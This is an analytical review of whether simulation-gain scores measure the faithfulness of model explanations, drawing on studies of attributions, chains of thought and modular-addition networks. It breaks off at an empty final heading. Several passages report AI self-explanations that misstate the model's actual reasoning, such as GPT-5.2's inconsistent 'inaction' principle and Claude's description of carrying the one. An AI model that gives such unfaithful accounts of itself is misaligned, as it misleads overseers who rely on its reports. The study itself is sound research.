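# Do Student-Teacher Simulation Gains Measure the Faithfulness of Model Explanations?

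## What a simulation gain measures and what faithfulness means

Machine-learning models rarely show how they arrive at their outputs, so researchers have developed many ways to explain them. Some explanations mark the input words that supposedly mattered most. Others are a few sentences that a language model writes about its own answer. One way to score explanations is to test whether they help a student, human or machine, predict what the model, called the teacher, will do. Many researchers treat the improvement in the student's predictions as a measure of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the way the teacher reached its output.

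Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) introduce the score in *Evaluating Explanations* with an example from graduate admissions. An applicant who wants to know how a committee decides can study past applications and their outcomes, look for a pattern, and then guess outcomes they haven't seen. If the committee had attached its reasons to every past decision, someone who studied those as well should guess better. Pruthi and colleagues take the size of the improvement as an indication of how useful the reasons are. A note that the committee received far too many applications would have no value by this measure, because it wouldn't help anyone predict which new applicants would be admitted.

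In symbols, the teacher T turns an input x into an output f_T(x), and the student S makes a guess f_S(x). Simulation accuracy is

A(f_S, f_T) = E_x[ 1{f_S(x) = f_T(x)} ]

The term 1{…} equals 1 when guess and output agree and 0 when they differ, and E_x averages over the test inputs. A is therefore the share of test inputs on which the student matches the teacher. The correct answer to the task plays no part: when a teacher wrongly labels an admiring film review as negative, the student has to answer "negative" too. The simulation gain is the difference between two such accuracies:

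simulation gain = A(with explanations) − A(without explanations)

The subtraction matters because a student can agree with a competent teacher without learning anything about it. One of the teachers in *Evaluating Explanations* classifies 93.5% of film reviews correctly. A student who classified every review correctly without learning from this teacher would still match it 93.5% of the time.

The test is older than the formula. Doshi-Velez and Kim, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), proposed two tasks for human subjects. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, the output and an explanation, and works out what change to the input would produce a different output. Hase and Bansal, in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), made counterfactual simulation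 easier to score by editing the input themselves and asking for the new output. They also added a baseline without explanations by having 32 undergraduates predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. Most of the five explanation methods made no clear difference. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the model's behaviour around one input, raised accuracy by 11 points on tabular data. A method that compares inputs with typical cases raised it by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test. Hase and Bansal valued the test because they took successful prediction as a sign that a person understands why the model acts as it does.

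### Two ways to run the test

Pruthi and colleagues replaced the undergraduates with a trained student. The teacher first labels a set of inputs, and an explanation method produces an explanation for each label. One copy of the student learns from the inputs and labels alone, while another also learns from the explanations. Both copies then label new inputs without seeing explanations, and the experimenter compares their labels with the teacher's. Withholding the explanations at test time guards against label leakage, in which an explanation reveals the teacher's answer and the student copies it.

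*Evaluating Explanations* tries two ways of training a neural network student on highlighted words. Attention regularization adds a penalty to the training objective based on the student's attention, which is the set of weights it distributes over the words of its input. The penalty grows as these weights depart from an even distribution over the highlighted words. Multitask learning trains the student to predict both the teacher's label and which words the explanation highlights. Both tasks use the same internal parameters, so learning to find the highlighted words can improve the student's label predictions.

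A prompted student does not learn in this way. It is usually a language model that reads one explanation and makes one prediction. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader of that explanation would expect the model to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader.

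Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) built the version of this protocol that several later papers use in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. For example, the teacher receives a short description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains the decision. The experimenters then pick a counterfactual input, which is a second patient from the same dataset whose description differs in at most two features. The student sees the original description, the teacher's answer and the second description, and predicts what the teacher will decide about the second patient. It then predicts again with the teacher's explanation added. Finally, the teacher decides the second case, and the experimenters check both predictions against that decision.

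From the two accuracies Mayne and colleagues compute the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

The denominator is the largest gain possible over the baseline. If explanations raise the student's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the simulation gain is 10 percentage points out of a possible 30, so NSG is 33%. A rise from 85% to 95% is also a gain of 10 points, but only 15 were possible, so NSG is 67%. An NSG of 100% means that the student predicts perfectly with the explanations, 0% means that they did not change its accuracy, and a negative value means that the student did better without them. The normalization makes teachers with different baselines easier to compare, but the score becomes noisy when the baseline is close to 100%.

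Some experiments fall between the two protocols. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, put a batch of explained examples into a language model's prompt and then test it on new inputs without explanations, so the student learns from examples without any change to its parameters. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the student is trained but also receives explanations of the test inputs, which makes leakage possible again.

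Whether an explanation appears to help a student can depend on the protocol. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested both protocols on models that answer questions about Wikipedia passages. One type of explanation named the sentence in the passage that had most influenced the answer. With Llama-3-8B as the teacher, these explanations raised a prompted student's accuracy by 16.9 points but lowered a trained student's by 1.0. The same teacher's chain of thought, the step-by-step text it writes before answering, raised the prompted student's accuracy by 24.0 points and the trained student's by 15.3.

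Hong and Roth attribute the discrepancy to the students' different needs, since a prompted student needs information it can use immediately, while a trained student needs a pattern it can learn. The trained student also sees the passage at test time, whereas the printed template for the prompted student includes the two questions and the teacher's first answer but not the passage. An explanation that quotes the passage therefore gives the prompted student source text it would otherwise lack, which may also account for some of the 16.9 points.

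### What the trained student showed

Before comparing machine explanations, Pruthi and colleagues checked that their score responds to explanations that people would call good. They used film reviews in which human annotators had marked the passages that would encourage or discourage a viewer. The student was BERT, a pretrained language model that was standard at the time. With 600 training reviews, it matched the annotators' labels 75.5% of the time without the marked passages and 81.5% with them, using attention regularization. With 1,200 reviews, the gain shrank to 2.9 points (from 81.1% to 84.0%). With multitask learning instead, the marked passages gave no gain at 600 reviews and 1.4 points at 1,200. The researchers then unmarked words at random, eventually all of them, and the student's accuracy fell as they unmarked more (the correlation was −0.72).

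These results show that the score can detect a difference in quality between explanations, but not that it detects faithfulness to a neural network, because the teachers here were people. Human annotators supplied both the labels and the marked passages, and nobody checked whether they had based their labels on the words they marked.

Another experiment replaced the annotators with a neural teacher, a BERT classifier trained on film reviews, and compared seven attribution methods. An attribution marks the parts of the input that supposedly mattered most, and here each method marked the top 10% of words. The methods largely disagreed about which words these were, with one pair agreeing on 49% of them and no other pair on more than 30%. The students' scores separated the methods more clearly. With 1,000 training examples and attention regularization, a BERT student without explanations matched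 the teacher on 91.5% of reviews. Marking the words that received the most attention in the teacher raised this to 93.9%, and integrated gradients raised it to 92.6%. Integrated gradients adds up the teacher's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank input to the real one. With LIME, the student matched the teacher on 91.3% of reviews.

Attention ranked first for every BERT student, under multitask learning as well as attention regularization, which could favour explanations made from attention. For BiLSTM students, which are an older type of recurrent network, attention was among the top methods, along with integrated gradients and a related method called layer conductance. The rankings agreed moderately across all pairs of student and learning method, with an average rank correlation of 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement). The differences did not carry over to people. Crowdworkers predicted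 the teacher with 68% accuracy after studying LIME explanations and 69% after studying attention explanations, which is not a significant difference.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and prediction

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), whose definitions many later papers cite, defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing people find the explanation. A system can have either without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will produce plausible text, but that text may have no connection to how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who consults a model that predicts reoffending and takes its explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that setting, a convincing but unfaithful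 explanation may be the worst outcome.

They add that people cannot assess faithfulness by reading explanations, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation is true of the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it will be wrong for some inputs and should be judged by whether it is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs.

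Simulation tests at least don't rely on readers' opinions, because a prediction either matches the teacher's output or doesn't. An explanation can be plausible without helping readers predict that output. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It answered "yes" and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered "no". The explanation was sensible and factually sound, but it led readers to the wrong prediction. Across their experiments, how plausible people found an explanation did not correlate with the share of counterfactual questions on which it led to the right prediction.

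An explanation can also let a student predict the teacher's outputs while misdescribing how the teacher computes them. Suppose the teacher is a program that decides whether a whole number is divisible by 9 by carrying out the division, and someone explains its outputs by saying that it adds up the digits and checks whether the sum is divisible by 9. A student who believes this will predict every output correctly, because the two procedures always give the same answer, even though the program never adds up any digits. The explanation has perfect behavioural predictiveness (the power to let someone anticipate the teacher's outputs) but lacks mechanistic faithfulness (a match with the teacher's internal computation).

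Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the same distinction under other names. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness when it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness when its steps match the model's internal mechanisms. Their formal definition treats an explanation as an algorithm that implies a particular internal state s_i at each layer i of the network. The explanation is faithful to the extent that these states are close to the network's actual states x_i over a stated range of inputs. Most explanations that students receive are too loose to be judged by this standard. For example, saying that a patient's age decided the diagnosis implies no particular state at layer 12. A mechanistic test of such an explanation has to be coarser, such as checking whether age has the stated influence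 inside the network.

Current papers use the word "faithfulness" in both senses. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define it as accuracy about the model's behaviour on a particular input, and argue that even this definition is so loose that accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Measures also disagreed about the attribution methods in *Evaluating Explanations*. LIME helped BERT students little under attention regularization, yet it ranked first on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two common measures of faithfulness. Sufficiency checks whether the teacher keeps its answer when it sees only the marked words, and comprehensiveness checks whether its confidence falls when those words are removed. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that these measures suit LIME because it learns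 from sentences with words removed in a similar way.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) reports simulation accuracy as "simulational model faithfulness", and Mayne and colleagues describe explanations with an NSG of 1 as perfectly faithful. Poché and colleagues use a similar test but say it measures usefulness, which they contrast with faithfulness. Hong and Roth also allow that explanations that improve prediction may differ in how faithful they are to the algorithm.

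In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) say that a faithful chain of thought accurately describes the model's internal computation. They note that this computation is not directly observable and measure faithfulness by NSG instead. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would say the hard part is understanding a network's internal states, since anyone with access to the network can record them exactly. Either way, NSG counts matches between predicted and actual outputs and contains no term for an internal state, so it measures behavioural predictiveness for the particular student and inputs used. Whether it also measures mechanistic faithfulness depends on whether an explanation must be true of the teacher's computation to improve the student's predictions.

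## From matching predictions to matching reasoning

The best argument that a helpful explanation must be true of the teacher starts from the purpose of explanations. People usually ask how a decision was made because they want to know what to expect next. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the answer, and a doctor wants to know which patients a diagnostic model will get wrong. Mayne and colleagues base their score on this purpose, holding that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. In their heart disease task, for example, a model may give opposite answers about two patients who differ only in age. Age must have made the difference, so a faithful explanation should mention it, and a reader who knows that age matters can better predict the answer for the other patient.

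LIME already works this way, since its simple model has to reproduce the outputs of the model it explains. Mayne and colleagues treat a self-explanation, a model's verbal account of its own answer, as another simple stand-in for a complicated model and judge it by the same standard.

They also have a practical reason. Many earlier tests looked for failures, for example by planting a misleading hint in a question and checking whether the model's explanation mentioned using it. Newer models are misled by fewer hints, so these tests find fewer cases to examine. Prediction tests don't have this problem, because any competent model changes its answer when the relevant facts change. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, also point out that researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare a proposed one with. A prediction test doesn't require one, since it needs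 only the teacher's next answer.

### The model assumption

The argument so far is that a faithful explanation should produce a gain. Treating a gain as a sign of faithfulness reverses that inference, which requires another premise. Jacovi and Goldberg found such a premise behind much of the work they surveyed. They named it the model assumption, the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They stated it explicitly so that others could examine it, and left it to later work to determine whether it is valid.

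It follows from the assumption that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. When the explanation is a small model, such as a decision tree, researchers can run it and the original model on the same inputs and measure how often they agree, a score they call fidelity. Nobody can run an English sentence on an input, so a student reads the sentence and makes the decision instead, which makes simulation accuracy a kind of fidelity.

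It also follows that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations of models that make the same decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe how Wiegreffe and Pinter used this rule to find counterexamples by training one model to copy another's predictions but yield different explanations.

The words "if and only if" join two claims. The first, that models which reason alike will predict alike, is hard to dispute, at least when the models contain no randomness. But inferring faithfulness from the gain requires the converse, that models which predict alike also reason alike. The program that divides by 9 and the one that adds up the digits are a counterexample to the converse, and an example with two imaginary lenders shows what this means for the gain.

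### Two lenders with the same answers

Suppose a bank approves a loan when an applicant meets at least two of three conditions: a steady income, low debt and no missed payments. One possible teacher counts the conditions the applicant meets and checks whether the total is at least two. Another stores a table of all eight combinations, each marked "approve" or "reject", and looks up the applicant's row.

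A student learns that the bank approved someone with a steady income, low debt and some missed payments, and has to predict the decision for the seven other combinations. Without an explanation, the student might expect the bank to approve only applicants with both a steady income and low debt. That prediction is right for five of the seven. It is wrong for the two applicants who meet only one of those two conditions but have never missed a payment. The student then reads that the bank counts the conditions and approves when at least two hold, and gets all seven right. The simulation gain is 29 percentage points and the NSG is 100%. These figures are the same for the counting teacher and the table teacher, but the explanation is true only of the counting teacher.

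The same holds for any pair of teachers like this. Let x be the original input, x′ the counterfactual input and e the explanation. The student's guess about x′ is g(x, f_T(x), x′, e) with the explanation and g(x, f_T(x), x′) without it, so

simulation gain = E[ 1{g(x, f_T(x), x′, e) = f_T(x′)} ] − E[ 1{g(x, f_T(x), x′) = f_T(x′)} ]

This formula depends on the teacher only through f_T, the function from its inputs to its outputs. Two teachers with the same function therefore produce the same gain for a given set of explanations, even when the explanations are true of only one teacher. The same holds for a trained student, because the labels it learns from are also values of f_T. If the teacher's answers are partly random, the probabilities of those answers replace f_T. The two teachers only need to agree on the inputs used in the test.

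The difference between the lenders matters to anyone who wants to change them. Raising the counting teacher's threshold from two to three reverses the decision for three kinds of applicant, while editing one row of the table reverses it for only one. An engineer who believed the explanation would look for a threshold in the table teacher and find none. The lenders also show a problem with the rule that models with the same decisions should receive the same explanation, because a method that truthfully reported counting for one lender and a table for the other would break it.

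The derivation holds the explanation fixed, whereas real language models write their own. If each lender described itself, the descriptions could differ, and so could the gains. That difference would come from the texts, however, so swapping the texts would swap the gains. Whether a teacher's text reflects its own process is a separate empirical question. Mayne and colleagues concede that a gain does not settle it, because any plausible explanation might help by adding context or by tying the student's expectations to the teacher's original answer.

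### Clocks and pizzas

Real networks can also give the same answers by different means. Most of the examples involve modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 makes 2. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Neel Nanda trained a small network on modular addition with 113 numbers. The network first memorized the training sums, getting all of them right but failing on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it had learned a general procedure and got nearly all the new sums right too. The early and late versions give the same answers on the training sums, so a test using only those sums could not show whether the network had memorized the answers or was calculating them.

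Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported a closer parallel to the two lenders in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained networks on addition with 59 numbers and found that networks with perfect accuracy seemed to use different algorithms. Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, so 8 o'clock plus 6 o'clock gives 2 o'clock. The pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers. For 8 and 6, this point lies in the direction of 7 o'clock. For 1 and 1, which also sum to 2, it lies at 1 o'clock, directly opposite. Every pair that sums to 2 has its halfway point on the line through 1 and 7, so the network can find the answer from the line the point is on.

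Each network gives every candidate answer c a score and outputs the candidate with the highest one. If w is the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle, the scores for a + b are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the same for every c and, with 59 numbers, is never zero, so both formulas pick the same answer. But the factor makes the pizza scores weak when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. It got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle, and 91.4% with three.

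Zhong and colleagues used these scores, among other evidence, to tell the networks apart. In the network they identified as a pizza, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores on each isolated circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. A student who predicts only the final answers never sees the scores, so an explanation that the network adds angles would help equally with both networks. A test in which the student also predicts the teacher's confidence could separate them.

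The interpretation of the clock network is disputed. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) mapped the activity of first-layer neurons in the trained networks published by Zhong and colleagues, for every pair of numbers. The points on the map would form a circle if a network had added the angles. In both networks they filled a disc, as they would if the network had combined the two positions the way the pizza algorithm does. In hundreds of newly trained networks, both designs produced nearly the same pattern. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

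If they are right, the clock network is an example of a wrong explanation that predicts perfectly, and the networks no longer illustrate two algorithms with the same answers. The explanation that the clock network adds the angles implies the right answer to every sum, so researchers had to look inside the network to find evidence against it.

Sometimes a wider range of inputs exposes a difference in mechanism. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to work out the final order of several objects after a series of rearrangements. Some models combined neighbouring rearrangements, then combined the results, and so on through the layers. Others first determined whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, then combined rearrangements in a similar way to choose among the rest. Chance largely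 determined which mechanism a model learned. The mechanism sometimes affected accuracy on long sequences, so testing on them could reveal a wrong explanation that short sequences would not.

### What counts as the same reasoning

Whether two networks reason alike also depends on how detailed a description one uses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats the clock and the pizza as two versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets one recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron responds to a group of numbers that includes the answer, and many such groups together identify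 the answer. The paper compares the differences between networks to those between two programs that search a graph by the same method but store their data differently.

Cognitive scientists drew these distinctions in the 1980s. In *Vision* (1982), David Marr separated three levels of describing an information-processing system: what it computes and why, which representations and algorithm it uses, and how its hardware carries out the algorithm. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. He wanted to know when a program that reproduces people's answers also models how they think. He looked for evidence beyond matching answers, such as whether the program needs more steps on the problems that take people longer.

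In Pylyshyn's terms, the two lenders are weakly equivalent because they make the same decisions, but not strongly equivalent because they reach those decisions by different processes. The model assumption is therefore wrong to infer strong equivalence from weak equivalence. In Marr's terms, a simulation gain is evidence about what the teacher computes, but it does not establish which algorithm the teacher uses.

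*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) makes a parallel argument about science. A model can predict a natural phenomenon correctly on every input and still work differently from the phenomenon. Researchers can build known causal structure into the model, but this guarantees a match only down to the level of detail they specify. Below that level, the model may use any mechanism that fits the data. A description of a network's reasoning has the same limit, because two networks may go through the same steps but carry out each one differently.

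### What the explanation claims

Defenders of the simulation test can accept all this and reply that many explanations are not about algorithms. Someone who says that age decided a diagnosis may mean only that a younger patient would have received a different one. That claim is about the teacher's function, and the right way to check it is to change the age and see whether the teacher's answer changes. Natural test cases may not settle it if age always varies together with something else. The same-function argument does not apply to such claims, because a claim about the function is either true of both lenders or false of both. For instance, both lenders treat the three conditions as interchangeable, even though only one lender counts them.

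Schuster and Boge describe a similar division in the philosophy of science. On a mechanistic view, an explanation has to identify the parts of a system and show how they work together. On a functionalist view, a mathematical description that predicts the system accurately can explain it, even if it makes no claims about the system's parts. They think both kinds of explanation are useful, and which to choose depends on the purpose.

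Shanklin and colleagues examine how the choice of test depends on the claim by analysing eight measures of faithfulness for attributions and for selected parts of the input. Each measure requires choosing which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. These choices reflect an interpretation of the explanation. Highlighting a set of words might mean that the prediction depends on them, which calls for a test of comprehensiveness, or that they are enough for the prediction, which calls for a test of sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is not fully specified until someone settles what the explanation means.

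Their main case is also about loans, where US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 points to a risk score, but only when they occur together. A past delinquency adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that would split the joint effect equally, giving 2 points to each of the two interacting factors. A notice with two reasons would then name the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either the delinquency or the inquiries. The notice is accurate if "principal reasons" means the largest shares of the score, and misleading if it means the most useful things to correct.

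Behavioural tests can check either reading, because both concern only how the score changes with the application. Shanklin and colleagues limit their framework to such tests and exclude those that intervene on the model itself. They mention the view that an explanation is faithful when the model's internal computation runs through it, but as a rival conception of faithfulness. Their analysis therefore helps people choose among behavioural measures, but does not show that behaviour is the right standard for every explanation.

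Matching predictions is the wrong standard when an explanation describes steps. For example, an explanation by Anthropic's model Claude described adding numbers by carrying the one, but its internal computation used a different method. Every correct method of addition gives the same sum, so correct predictions of Claude's sums are no evidence that it carried the one.

### What a failed prediction shows

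The case of the lenders contradicts only half of the model assumption. The other half, that models which reason alike predict alike, supports a more modest use of the test. If an explanation correctly describes how a teacher decides, predictions that follow from it should match the teacher's answers. A failed prediction therefore counts against the explanation, while a successful one is consistent with any explanation that implies the same answer.

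Mayne and colleagues told GPT-5.2 about a vehicle that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers at risk, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve, so a consistent policy of inaction could not have produced both answers.

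Bayes' rule illustrates how much more a failed prediction can reveal than a successful one. Each result multiplies the odds that an explanation is true by the probability of that result if the explanation is true, divided by its probability if the explanation is false. Suppose that true explanations lead to correct predictions 95% of the time, and that false ones do so 75% of the time because a student can often get a yes-or-no answer right by luck. A correct prediction then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.75, or about 1.3. An incorrect one multiplies them by 0.05/0.25, which cuts them to a fifth. If two explanations imply all the same answers, as counting and the table do, the ratio between them is always 1, so no number of predictions can tell them apart.

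A student's wrong prediction is strong evidence that an explanation is unfaithful only if true explanations rarely lead to wrong predictions. But the student may misread a true explanation or lack knowledge that it needs. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the student also has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues reduce the risk of individual misreadings by using five different models as students, although all five could share the same misreading. They call an explanation highly misleading only if all five make the wrong prediction, which happened with 15.1% of explanations from the smallest Qwen 3 model and 7.7% of those from GPT-5.2.

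The teacher may also be inconsistent. Mayne and colleagues collected one answer per input, so a mismatch could be due to chance. They therefore had two of the teachers answer the counterfactual questions many times, and calculated the score of an ideal student that always predicts the teacher's most common answer. For Qwen3-32B, the ideal student's NSG was 77.8%, compared with a measured 35.6%. For gemma-3-27B-it, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Randomness explains only about a third of the gap between the measured score and 100% for Qwen, and about a seventh for Gemma.

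Finally, a teacher may reason differently about the second input. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests comparing similar inputs make a separate assumption, that a model makes similar decisions on them if and only if its reasoning is similar. If that assumption is wrong, GPT-5.2 could have followed its stated principle in the first dilemma and something else in the second. Its explanation would then be true of the first decision but not as a general policy. Since every explanation simplifies, how often an explanation fails matters more than whether it ever fails.

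If misreadings, randomness and changes of reasoning together made true explanations fail 20% of the time instead of 5%, a failed prediction in the earlier calculation would multiply the odds by 0.8 instead of 0.2. A correct prediction would multiply them by about 1.07.

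## How an explanation can help a student while misdescribing the teacher

The counting explanation helped the student predict the table lender because it implied the right decision for every applicant. An explanation can also raise a student's accuracy when it is much less closely connected to the teacher, or not connected at all. It may reveal the answer, make the student better at the task, or give the student more to learn from during training.

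### Giving away the answer

Suppose that an attribution method highlights the first word of a text whenever the teacher answers "yes" and the second word whenever it answers "no". These highlights nearly always misidentify the words that influenced the teacher, since few decisions depend on the first or second word of a text. But a student who has learned the pattern will predict every answer from the highlights. If the student was right 70% of the time without them, the gain is 30 points and the NSG is 100%, which is the most that even a perfectly accurate explanation could score.

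Few people would use such a method on purpose, but ordinary explanations often have the same effect. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, measured how often this happens by showing a student only the explanation, without the question. If the student could still predict the answer, they counted the explanation as leaking. By this test, explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time for multiple-choice questions about common sense, and about 97% of the time for judging how two sentences relate logically. In one of their examples, the question is what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, and "exhaustion" is one of three options. A model's explanation was that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted, so a student hardly needs the question to predict the answer.

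Hase and colleagues treat leakage as a problem with the score rather than the explanation, because a good reason for an answer will usually point to the answer. They try to correct the score by averaging the gains from leaking and non-leaking explanations. When an explanation leaks the answer, the student succeeds whether or not the stated reason was the teacher's reason. A model that writes its explanation after answering can make up any reason that fits the answer and still produce a gain.

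Counterfactual tests are less vulnerable to explanations that reveal the teacher's decision. In the heart disease test, the student already knows the teacher's decision about the first patient, so an explanation that repeats it adds nothing. A trained student can't copy from explanations at test time because it doesn't receive any. To check that this protects the score, Pruthi and colleagues used highlights whose position revealed the teacher's decision, marking the first tenth of each review the teacher called positive and the second tenth of each it called negative. After training on 1,000 reviews, a BERT student using attention regularization matched the teacher 82.8% of the time, compared with 91.5% without explanations. It had presumably learned to attend to the openings of reviews, which contained little useful information.

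### Learning the task instead of the teacher

A student that knew only the true labels would match this teacher on about 93.5% of reviews. Without explanations, the smaller BERT student matched it on 92.6% after training on 2,000 reviews. Explanations could close this gap just by making the student better at labeling film reviews correctly. Highlighting "poorly acted" might help in this way even if the teacher had ignored the phrase.

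With explanations made from the teacher's attention, the same student reached 95.2%. To see what the extra 1.7 points mean, let p be the share of the teacher's correct answers that the student matches, and q the share of the teacher's mistakes that it repeats. Its simulation accuracy is then

A = 0.935p + 0.065q

A student that knows only the true labels has p = 1 and q = 0. Even with p = 1, reaching 95.2% requires q to be at least 0.26, so the student must have repeated at least a quarter of the teacher's mistakes, which skill at the task cannot explain.

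The student probably repeated more than 26% of the teacher's mistakes, because a student with p = 1 and q = 0.26 would classify about 98% of reviews correctly, compared with the teacher's 93.5%. There are only two labels, so the student is right whenever it disagrees with a mistaken teacher, and its accuracy is 0.935p + 0.065(1 − q). If the student is no more accurate than the teacher, it must have repeated at least 63% of the mistakes.

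By the same calculation, the student without explanations must have repeated at least 43% of the teacher's mistakes, so the repeated mistakes are not enough to show that the explanations revealed the teacher's weaknesses. That student had learned from labels that included mistakes, it was built on the same type of pretrained model as the teacher, and some reviews would mislead almost any classifier. Both percentages are minimums, so they do not measure how much the explanations added. Labels alone could also take a student past 93.5%, since with 8,000 reviews and no explanations it reached 94.9%. The 95.2% is therefore good evidence that the student had learned to imitate this particular teacher and that attention explanations let it do so from fewer examples, but weaker evidence that the highlighted words led the teacher to its answers.

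Researchers could learn more by reporting agreement separately for inputs the teacher gets wrong. If explanations raise agreement only where the teacher is right, the student has probably learned the task. In their crowdworker study, Pruthi and colleagues similarly chose reviews so that the teacher got half of them wrong. A worker who judged every review correctly would have scored only 50% at predicting the teacher's answers.

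Prompted students can pick up facts about the task in the same way. One of Hong and Roth's follow-up questions asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the student predicted that the teacher would answer 1890. The teacher's chain of thought stated that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Eastern one. After reading this, the student correctly predicted that the teacher would give no answer. The student had learned a fact about the passage, which any careful reader could have supplied. Much of the help from chains of thought was of this kind, since most of the gain remained when Hong and Roth substituted another model's chain of thought.

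They also tested explanations that were false by design, using a template to present a random sentence from the passage as the one the model mainly relied on. These explanations still raised the student's accuracy in predicting Llama-3-8B by 4.5 points on average, compared with 16.9 for the top-ranked sentence. The passages are short, so the random draw must sometimes have picked the top-ranked sentence, which could account for part of the 4.5 points. The rest may have come from facts in the other sentences, which the student could not otherwise see.

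### Features that go together

An explanation can also name the wrong feature of the input and still predict well, if that feature usually accompanies the right one. Suppose a bank's model approves loans based on income alone, but explains that it approves people who live in certain postcodes. High earners tend to live in those postcodes, so the two rules give the same decision for 95% of applicants. A student predicts 70% of decisions correctly without the explanation and 95% by following it, for a simulation gain of 25 points and an NSG of 83%.

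The student with the explanation is wrong about every applicant for whom the rules give different answers, such as a well-paid doctor in a poor district. A student without the explanation would probably have got some of these cases right. The explanation therefore makes predictions worse in exactly the cases that could show which feature the bank uses, but these are only one case in twenty.

More generally, if a false rule agrees with the teacher on a share r of the test inputs and the student's accuracy without explanations is b, then

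simulation gain = r − b

NSG = (r − b) / (1 − b)

Any false rule that agrees with the teacher more often than the student did without it will produce a gain. A true explanation would raise the bank's score to 100% only if students always understood it. If they misread it for one applicant in twenty, the true and false explanations would get the same score.

The mistake still matters to people who act on the explanation. An applicant might move house to get a loan, which would not affect the decision. A regulator might order the bank to remove postcodes from a model that doesn't use them. The student's score would also fall if the bank expanded into a city where income and postcode gave the same decision for only 60% of applicants. A student using the explanation there would predict correctly 60% of the time, which is worse than the original student did without it.

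Unlike the counting explanation of the table lender, the postcode explanation implies some wrong decisions, so a test of behaviour can expose it. The tester has to change the postcode while keeping the income fixed, or look for real applicants with unusual combinations of the two. The heart disease test partly does this by comparing patients who differ in only one or two features. But the patients come from the same dataset, so combinations that are rare there will also be rare in the test.

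The film reviews suggest that something similar to the imaginary bank case happens in real tests. Two of the attribution methods compared by Pruthi and colleagues, attention and layer conductance, shared only 22% of their highlighted words, but they helped a BiLSTM student about equally, raising it from 71.1% to 78.1% and 79.5%. If one method found the words that the teacher relied on most, the other mostly highlighted different ones. A negative review usually contains many words that point to the same verdict, and a student can learn from any of them. The methods may also measure different kinds of importance, so both could be partly right.

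### Random and scrambled explanations

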